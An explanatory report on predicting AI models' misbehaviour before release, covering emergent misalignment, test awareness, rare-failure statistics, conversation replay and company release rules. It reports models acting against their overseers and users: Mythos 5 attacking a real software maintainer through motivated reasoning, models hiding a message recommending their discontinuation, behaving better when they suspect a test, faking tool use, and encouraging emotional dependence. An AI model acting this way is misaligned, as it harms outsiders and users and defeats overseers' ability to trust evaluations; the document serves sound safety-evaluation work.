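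The effect is less universal than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models, training each one twice. It appeared both times in only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). A developer who first tried a training recipe on a small model to save money could therefore have seen nothing wrong. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a fall in alignment in all four models it tested, including one large open model that Schreiber and Goldstein had not tried.

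Schreiber and Goldstein call the problem avoidable, because models usually learn the task before they become misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding skill after 8 of 40 training steps, and its alignment had not yet measurably declined. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, the researchers could have stopped training before it appeared and kept at least 90% of the skill. But they could tell when to stop because they ran a broad alignment test throughout training, which a developer would do only if they already suspected the problem.

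Screening the training data is another possible defence, but it has gaps. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, describes models trained on two harmless datasets, one of aesthetic preferences and one of scatological ones. The models gave misaligned answers 5.9% and 4.5% of the time, respectively, compared with 4.0% for models trained on deliberately bad code in an earlier experiment. Either harmless oddities in the data can cause the same misalignment, or the usual test counts some merely odd answers as misaligned.

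Looking inside the model may be more useful. Wang and colleagues trained models on good and bad examples mixed in different proportions. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to repair a model that insecure code had misaligned. But the team knew which fault to look for, and a developer checking a new model often won't.

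### Whether a published effect is still a surprise

Developers have been able to foresee this kind of effect since Betley and colleagues reported it. It is harder to predict whether a particular dataset will cause it in a particular model, and researchers have begun to test how well anyone can.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, collected more than 5,000 cases covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of misbehaviour, including sycophancy and deception. In each case, a forecasting model receives a sample of the training data and a description of the model being trained, and predicts whether training will increase the misbehaviour by more than harmless training would. On a test set where guessing would be right 50% of the time, because half the answers were yes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%.

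A purpose-built system did better, at 69.7%. It uses a language model to read the dataset and rate how consistently the data pushes towards a given misbehaviour, and how broadly it pushes towards misbehaviour of any kind. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how common that misbehaviour was in earlier training runs and how often the model being trained showed it beforehand. Chen and colleagues fitted the system on weaker models and tested it on stronger ones, which is the situation a developer is in before training its next model.

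A developer could use a forecaster that is wrong three times in ten to decide where to test first, but could hardly use it to justify skipping the test. The forecaster also predicts only whether misbehaviour on multiple-choice questions will increase, not by how much. When Chen and colleagues removed suspicious examples from a real dataset, the resulting models usually chose better answers to those questions but did little better in open-ended conversations.

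Other work predicts where the effect will spread. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measures how similar each test question is to the training data inside the model before training. Across all twelve settings tested, less similar questions were less likely to bring out misaligned answers after training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly found that a model's internal response to a question before training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. A developer could therefore choose test questions by their internal similarity to the training data, and might find connections that are not obvious from reading them.

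Good behaviour learned in training does not reliably extend to new situations either. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which almost eliminated the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas. When they instead trained models on cases resembling the test, the models improved on that test but not on separate audits. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". A developer who fixes a fault by training on examples like those in its test can therefore no longer rely on that test to show that the fault is gone.

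### The same model in other circumstances

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's circumstances change its behaviour. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave 23 models jobs in 11 simulated settings and collected 628,653 samples of what the models did. In one setting, the model picks out messages that a chief executive should see, and one message recommends discontinuing the model. The researchers counted how often the model left that message out.

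They varied twelve factors independently of each other. Six were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to a model pursuing an aim of its own, such as a threat to replace it or a conflict between its goal and people's goals. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and instructions about how independently to act. The researchers then fitted this formula:

odds of misbehaviour = e^(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

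Here b sets the starting level for a given model and setting, and each c is the effect of one factor. Because the effects add in the exponent, each factor multiplies the odds.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases, and three changes in its circumstances each double the odds of misbehaviour. Together, they raise the odds from 1:99 to 8:99, a rate of 7.5%. If the starting rate were 33%, the same changes would raise it to 80%. A developer who measured the rate only without these changes would greatly underestimate the rate with them, by an amount that depends on the starting rate.

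Strategic and non-strategic factors explained behaviour about equally well. When giving a model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with people's, made a clear difference, it raised misbehaviour, as expected, in 92% of cases. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything mattered little. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues take this as some evidence that prominent details of the situation influence models more than the likely consequences do, though their scenarios mentioned consequences less prominently than threats or conflicts.

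Adding more irrelevant material to the test scenario made Anthropic's models misbehave more often and Meta's less often, and made almost no difference to Google's. A tester comparing these companies' models could therefore change the result, probably without meaning to, by choosing how much to include.

The effects of circumstances on misbehaviour may carry over to real use better than the rates of misbehaviour do. The models almost never misbehaved in the first versions of the settings, so the researchers changed the settings until the models did. They made these changes using random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, to avoid favouring any one explanation. This makes the comparison between factors fairer, but the rates still come from settings adjusted to produce misbehaviour. The researchers say it is unclear how well the results apply to more natural situations.

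Much smaller changes can also matter. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 45 models about choices with no wrong answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Adding "right?" to the end of the question changed how often models agreed by between −32 and +32 percentage points, depending on the model. Older models tended to agree more with this ending, and newer ones less. But ending the question with "maybe?" increased agreement in all 45 models, by 19.6 points on average. A sycophancy test that used only "right?" would have suggested that the newest models were no longer sycophantic.

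The software around a model can also affect its behaviour. Parikh had coding agents respond to users who insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with the user without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies when it ran in Google's own software, and in all six when it ran in another program. Six replies per program are too few to estimate a rate, but the results are a reason to test the finished product as well as the bare model.

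Tests before release can also miss behaviour that appears in long conversations, because most tests are short. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) showed that models gave up more correct answers as a user kept challenging them. In Parikh's four-turn pressure tests, models released since mid-2025 gave way 23% of the time, compared with 43% for the oldest third of models. The newer models did better in these short exchanges, but that is little evidence of how they would behave in a conversation that continues over many evenings.

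Behaviour can also drift during a long task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines how Anthropic's Mythos 5 came to attack a stranger's software project during an AISI test. As the task continued, the model's output included more and more claims that the stranger was simulated, although the evidence did not support them. Long tasks often exceed what a model can process at once, so software periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary. The summaries in this test described real people as "personas", and the model then worked from that description.

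Testers cannot cover every setting, but they can use known large effects to decide which settings to vary, and they can run some tests for as long as people will use the product. A developer can also limit the first release to settings it has tested. This is easier for a company that controls its own chatbot than for one whose model other companies build into products it will never see.

### When a model suspects a test

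Test results are also unreliable if a model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, the measured rate will be 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20%, or about 1.8%. If it suspects a test in only 1% of real conversations, its rate in use will be almost 20%. These rates are invented, and a model that suspects a test may not behave any differently. But a developer who does not know how much suspicion changes the model's behaviour cannot correct the measured rate.

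The effect seems to differ even between successive models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, an online researcher writing as peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. When the models were told that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison covers one task, so it is only an early indication. But a developer who found that one version ignored signs of testing could not assume the same of the next.

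Anthropic has tried to measure the influence of test awareness by examining a model's internal numbers for signs that it treats the situation as a test. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company's audits found that test awareness appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic says very little about whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without this information, readers have reason to trust the audit less but cannot tell how much less.

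### The Mythos 5 incident

A model can also behave worse when it believes a situation is artificial, because it may think nobody will get hurt. This was a plausible excuse for Mythos 5's behaviour in July 2026. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, as was then standard in AISI's cyber tests, and the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

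In the worst run, the model tried to push malicious code on the software maintainer mentioned earlier, whose project had nothing to do with the task. AISI (2026) reports no real-world harm. The model had described the people involved as part of the exercise, so it might have stopped if it had known they were real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident from just before the model submitted the code. A simulator supplied all the responses, so nothing could reach the internet. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary of the model's earlier work, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

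The researchers separately asked the model about the same situation. Once the summary contained about four clarifications, the model usually said that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, yet it still attacked when working on the task. Five of the other six models in this comparison showed the same inconsistency to some degree. A release test made of direct questions would have missed this inconsistency. AISI suggests that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but it lacked the information about that training to check.

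Mythos 5's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. One was that he must be an AI agent because his project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers' projects contain such files. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that he was simulated, which allowed the task to continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly. Motivated reasoning also makes tests harder to mark, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept the excuse.

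The team then ran eight models through 100 other simulated cybersecurity challenges, to see whether they would attempt a similar attack on outsiders.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
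| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but for reasons that suggest different things about them. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be too difficult, so its score partly reflects a lack of ability. A more capable model with the same tendency could score much worse, and GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, made some attempts. Anyone using such a test to decide on a release should therefore ask why the model held back, as well as how often.

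Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested for alignment. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs. AISI could not determine how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because it stated in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated. It may have attacked partly because it thought nothing was real.

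AISI recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says the situation is simulated. The replay supports this, since Mythos 5 used the same excuse about a real person and persisted when the summary contradicted it. A failed test can therefore still be a good reason to delay a release. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is a weak reason to go ahead, because it may show only that the model knows what testers want to see.

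The usual remedy is to make tests more realistic, but this is difficult too. In the *Propensity Inference* experiments, obvious signs of a test, such as a threat to replace the model, raised suspicion less than the researchers had expected, and subtler details had about as much effect. Replaying real conversations avoids some of these problems, because model outputs express suspicion of a test much less often there than in invented scenarios.

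### Failures too rare to appear

Even a perfectly realistic test that no model can recognise has a limit, which comes from its size. Suppose a model fails with probability p in each conversation, and one conversation has no effect on another. The chance that n test conversations contain no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

when p is small. The developer wants to know how large p could be without making a clean result implausible. By convention, a result is implausible if it would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np = −ln 0.05, which is 2.996, so the largest plausible value is

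p ≈ 3/n

If a developer sees no failures in a million test conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per million, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At that rate, a billion conversations would produce about 3,000 failures. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, the developer would need about three billion conversations without a failure.

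The rule also applies to the zeros in AISI's table. Opus 5.5 made no attempts in 300 runs, so its rate in such challenges could be as high as 1%. The limit may be higher, because the 300 runs used only 100 scenarios, three times each. If a model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, repeating one adds little information. If it depends entirely on the scenario, the test has only 100 independent results, and the limit is 3%.

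Developers have a similar problem when they generate a million test conversations from a few hundred templates. They also need to detect the failures that occur. If an automated grader catches only half of them, finding no failures in a million conversations is compatible with a rate of 6 failures per million.

A developer can learn more from the same number of questions by estimating, for each one, the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, as *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* proposes. A model may refuse a dangerous request almost every time and still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering it. A single reply would almost certainly look safe, but developers can often calculate the probability from the model's internal numbers without generating thousands of replies.

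Most of the risk tends to come from the few questions with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the probability for the most dangerous question that one would expect to find among n questions. The method assumes that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are numbers that the researchers estimate from the ten most dangerous questions in the test. Under this formula, −ln Q shrinks by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

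For example, suppose the worst of 100 questions has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance. If Q is the worst question's chance, −ln Q has fallen from 6.91 to 4.61, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. Taking two-thirds again gives 3.07 for 10,000 questions, or a chance of about 4.6%. Doing so once more gives 2.05 for 100,000 questions, or about 13%. So a developer who had seen no question with more than a 1% chance of a harmful answer could predict that real users would soon find one that gets a harmful answer about one time in eight.

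The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. When they forecast the risk from the most dangerous question across different test sizes, their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

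A tenfold error is large, but it may be acceptable for some decisions. If a developer's limit is one harmful answer in a million and the forecast is one in a billion, even a hundredfold error would not change the decision. If the forecast is one in two million, the developer should test more or add safeguards.

The method needs a clear definition of the behaviour, so a developer could not have used it to foresee misalignment caused by insecure code if nobody had thought to look for it. It also assumes that the test questions come from the same mix as those in real use. In these experiments a language model wrote both sets, so the match was guaranteed. A developer who wants to forecast how often a chatbot will make lonely users feel guilty for leaving needs test conversations like the ones those users have.

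## Forecasting behaviour by replaying real conversations

A company that already runs a popular chatbot has plenty of real conversations between users and its current model. It can take one, remove the model's last reply, and have the unreleased model write a new one. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation, and its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents it as an addition to tests with deliberately difficult prompts, which remain better for finding rare and severe harms.

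### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues describe the method in five steps. Call the unreleased model X and the current one Y.

1. Pick user messages at random from Y's recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. Have X write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
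4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the instructions for the graders (language models that label each reply), and count. If a grader flags 12 of 100,000 replies, the forecast for X is 12 per 100,000.
5. After releasing X, run the same graders on its real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

To estimate from invented tests how often the chatbot in the earlier example would guilt-trip its users, testers would need to know how many of those users were lonely. A random sample of real conversations already includes lonely people in the right proportion, as long as X's users resemble Y's.

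The developer has to fix the graders' instructions in advance, because it could otherwise adjust them later to make almost any forecast look accurate. Even then, a grader that misses half of all guilt-tripping will do so in both the replay and real use, so the forecast can match the measured rate while both are half the true rate.

Williams and colleagues tried the method on the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they answer. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, held between August 2025 and March 2026, with users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Their 20 categories of behaviour included 11 kinds of forbidden content, such as harassment. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of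 a web search.

### How good the forecasts were

To predict whether a behaviour would become more or less common, the team replayed conversations with both the new model and the old one and compared the rates. If something in the replay software halves every rate, the comparison still shows correctly which model has the higher one.

They compared the results with OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These hard-prompt tests covered nine of the 20 categories. In those nine, there were 13 cases where a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the replay correctly predicted the direction of about 84% of changes this large.

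However, a developer does not know in advance which rates will change that much. With smaller changes included, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16, a much narrower gap. The hard prompts were wrong about six of the larger changes. Three of these misses were ties on extremism, where neither the old nor the new model failed any of the test prompts, although the rate in real use had changed each time, once by a factor of almost 18.

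OpenAI reports that the forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. For example, if the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Forecasts generally fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

A simpler way to forecast is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the replay was no more accurate overall than this assumption. The table shows some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

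| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

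The replay predicted the new rate better than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This is roughly as expected, since assuming no change works well when little changes. The replay is more useful to a developer who wants warning of a sudden deterioration than the overall result suggests.

The overall result also depends on how one adds up the errors. Williams and colleagues gave each forecast a penalty:

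penalty = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast share of bad replies and q is the actual share. The penalty is smallest when p equals q. For rare behaviours, the forecast's penalty minus the penalty for using the old rate b is approximately

q ln(b/p) + p − b

For calculator hacking, in units of one per 100,000, this is 35.2 × ln(11.0/1.7) + 1.7 − 11.0, or about 56 in favour of the old rate. The same calculation gives about 97 in favour of the replay for lying about tools, and about 99 in favour of the old rate for fabricated facts. Emotional reliance contributes about 3. A few common kinds of dishonesty therefore determined which method scored better, and without fabricated facts the replay would have come out ahead. The score provides very little evidence of how well the method forecasts rarer harms.

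The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved the replay software and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real results. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either the old rates or the hard prompts. The final analysis shows a narrow advantage for the replay over the hard prompts (p = 0.047), but it includes corrections that the team made after seeing the results, and Williams and colleagues say that it should not count as confirmation.

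### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking is a small deception in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the team knew of in ChatGPT conversations across these releases. When the team later ran the audit on a replay of GPT-5.1, the audit found it. OpenAI could therefore have discovered the behaviour before release without anyone thinking to test for it. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

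For GPT-5.4, the replay suggested that calculator hacking had almost disappeared, when in fact it had more than tripled since GPT-5.2. To find out why, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were then the same as in real use, so any large difference in the rates had to come from the replay software. The total error splits into two parts:

forecast / actual = (forecast / self-replay) × (self-replay / actual)

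The first ratio measures the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's. The second measures how far the replay software departed from real conditions. With perfect software, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The software must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was running the model through different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since corrected. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the median error in a self-replay of GPT-5.5 was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as dishonesty. The card also reports no calculator hacking in the replay of GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is less reassuring because an earlier replay nearly missed the same behaviour.

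The real rate of a behaviour also changes after release. The team found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to ChatGPT's system prompt may explain part of this. A forecast that is accurate for the first fortnight can therefore be wrong by the second month. The team now thinks using only the most recent conversations would reduce this error.

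The last of the five steps, comparing the forecasts with what the model did, has proved the easiest to leave undone. OpenAI published forecasts in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) in April and warned that the method was "still experimental" and sometimes significantly biased. By July, OpenAI had changed the replay software so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with what GPT-5.5 had done. OpenAI says it will make such checks a priority. Until it does, outsiders can judge the method mainly by the GPT-5.4 study.

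### Whether a model can tell a replay from a test

Replayed conversations look much less like tests than the usual tests do. To measure this, the team collected GPT-5.2's replies in real conversations, replays and ordinary tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then read each exchange and judged whether it was real use or a test. Other monitors searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee it. Williams and colleagues give these results:

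| Source | Judged to be a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Across all the ordinary tests, the copy recognised 98.9–100% of exchanges as tests, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

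A model can recognise a test without thinking about that while answering. The copy identified almost every AIME problem as a test, but GPT-5.2 rarely reasoned about grading while solving one. The gap in the second and third columns is therefore better evidence that tests distort behaviour, and the replays resemble real use in those columns too.

In this comparison, GPT-5.2 replayed its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, a new model must continue from replies that its predecessor wrote, and might detect the change of style. Tools can also reveal that the conversation is a test. In a forum discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues, one participant said that models tend to mention being tested when a tool fails or a file has changed unexpectedly, and that this happens in real use too.

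### Replaying the work of agents

Tools also make replay harder. An agent may read files, run programs and send messages hundreds of times in one task. If the unreleased model took these actions for real, it could cause the damage the forecast is meant to prevent.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a model a real record and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. The model chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had them, which is close to chance.

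There is some evidence that the resulting forecasts are useful. A replay of OpenAI employees' coding tasks suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take highly unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored its employees' real use of the model, it saw increases of similar size. In a replay of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI cautions that its employees' work differs from its customers', so these results are mainly a guide to risks inside the company.

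### A public version for outside auditors

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so outsiders must take its forecasts largely on trust. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a substitute, WildChat, which is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their conversations published.

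Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in ChatGPT. About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Williams and colleagues made a similar comparison for three models and found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Estimates from WildChat correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

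That is rough, but better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also appeared in WildChat at close to its real rate, even though none of the original replies could have contained it. An outsider could therefore have found it without OpenAI's help.

The public version fails when models work as agents. In the six categories most closely tied to agentic work, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. Outside auditors also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which is sometimes the only evidence that a false statement was deliberate. Without that reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the increase was not statistically significant.

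Auditors can also use WildChat to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents difficult conversations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that GPT-5.4 might favour other OpenAI models. They are also unsure whether WildChat picks up serious misalignment or Petri's scores mostly reflect ordinary faults.

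A more basic weakness of WildChat for studying dependence is that most of the sampled conversations are probably too short for the user to become attached to the chatbot. About two-thirds contain no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

### What a replay can show about dependence

OpenAI's private replay did include emotional reliance. Williams and colleagues define this category as encouraging harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation in the user's relationship with the assistant, so it also covers some of the manipulation discussed earlier. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, slightly below GPT-5.2's actual rate of 12.6, but GPT-5.4's actual rate was 32.1.

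A threefold error is not unusual for this method, but this one would have misled OpenAI into expecting the problem to stay about the same or improve a little, when its rate rose to two and a half times the previous level. Assuming no change would have been slightly more accurate than the forecast. GPT-5.2's rate corresponds to about 25 replies in a sample of 200,000, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase. The forecast for replies that reinforce delusions or mania was also too low. One release is too little evidence to conclude that the method always underestimates such harms, but it gives no reason yet to rely on the method to forecast them.

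The main problem is that the grader labels only the last reply in one conversation, and more accurate forecasts would not solve this. If an isolated man reads "I'm always here if you want to talk" every night, the harm may come from the repetition, so the grader could reasonably pass each reply.

The same overall rate of flagged replies can affect people very differently, depending on who receives them. Suppose a man reads 30 replies a day for 60 days, 1,800 in all. If flagged replies are spread evenly across traffic, at 32.1 per 100,000, he should expect to see about 0.6 of them. If they all occur in the 1% of traffic that comes from people like him, his rate is 3.2%, and he should expect about 58. Since emotional use of ChatGPT is concentrated in a small group, a developer would learn more by also counting how many flagged replies each user receives.

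The replay also keeps the user's messages as he wrote them to the old model, but a warmer model might have led him to confide more, stay longer and come back the next night. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but those experiments concerned the rate of bad replies and covered far less than two months of conversation.

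Since at least GPT-5.5, OpenAI has also had models hold long conversations with simulated users who try to draw them into unhealthy attachment, and has graded every reply. A model that starts well but gives in after 20 messages can fail this test and still pass the replay. Because OpenAI designed the simulated users to be difficult, the failure rate does not show how often the problem occurs in real use. The replay gives realistic frequencies but leaves almost no time for a relationship to develop. Neither test can replace a trial that follows real people for weeks.

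Replaying conversations would probably have been more useful for the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI had an earlier version with the same users, and the new version flattered people in so many conversations that even single replies should have revealed it. But sycophancy is not among the 20 categories, so someone would have had to add it or hope to find it through the audit.

The method is least useful for a new kind of product. A company launching its first AI companion has no earlier conversations to replay, and one that adds a voice or a long memory has only conversations from people who used the chatbot without that feature. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their results would hold after a sudden change in what a model has available to it. They also studied only Thinking models, while ChatGPT's default model in late 2025 was GPT-5 Instant. A company with a new kind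 of product could borrow conversations from a similar service, if users had consented, or begin with a small release and replay those first conversations before each expansion. With a small release, the first users would be exposed to the model before anyone had a forecast for people like them.

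## Release rules in company frameworks and frontier AI laws

Even an accurate forecast of how often a model will encourage emotional reliance can stop a release only if someone has set beforehand which behaviours count, how much of each is too much, and who makes the final decision. AI companies began writing such rules in 2023, and their frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Most of these rules start from what a model can do, so a bad tendency usually matters only if the model is already capable enough to be dangerous.

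### Google's capability levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) centers on thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Google sets each one by identifying how a model could cause severe harm and then the minimum capability it would need to do so. The framework has levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research.

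A model reaches Google's manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if additional harm on a severe scale would reasonably follow. Google calls this level exploratory and classes manipulation as misuse, meaning that someone uses the model against other people.

Before the first public release of a new frontier model, Google tests how close the model is to each level. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each level, because a model could otherwise reach the level between two rounds of tests. If a model reaches a level, staff add safeguards and write a safety case, and an internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before release. If a model reaches no level, Google deems its risk acceptable.

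That last rule is the argument from inability, and it does not cover ordinary harms. Suppose a chatbot makes 2% of its users dependent on it but is no more persuasive than its rivals. It reaches none of the framework's levels, so the framework does not block its release. Google has other safety practices for less severe harms, and its staff may well test for dependence, but a bad result would not trigger this rule.

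Elsewhere in the framework, Google considers a model's propensities when deciding which risks to study and when judging whether safeguards are good enough for a model that could greatly accelerate AI research. The framework also sets a lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google may still release such a model if it is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would lead to significant harm. Propensity evidence can therefore justify releasing a capable model but not withholding a less capable one.

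When a model reaches the manipulation level, Google's staff consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model, whether other public models offer the same ability, and how often people have attempted such misuse. Google's list of considerations does not include the model's propensity to manipulate. This omission makes sense if the danger is a propagandist, who will tell the model to manipulate people whatever its tendencies are, but it makes less sense if the danger is the model manipulating its users without being told to.

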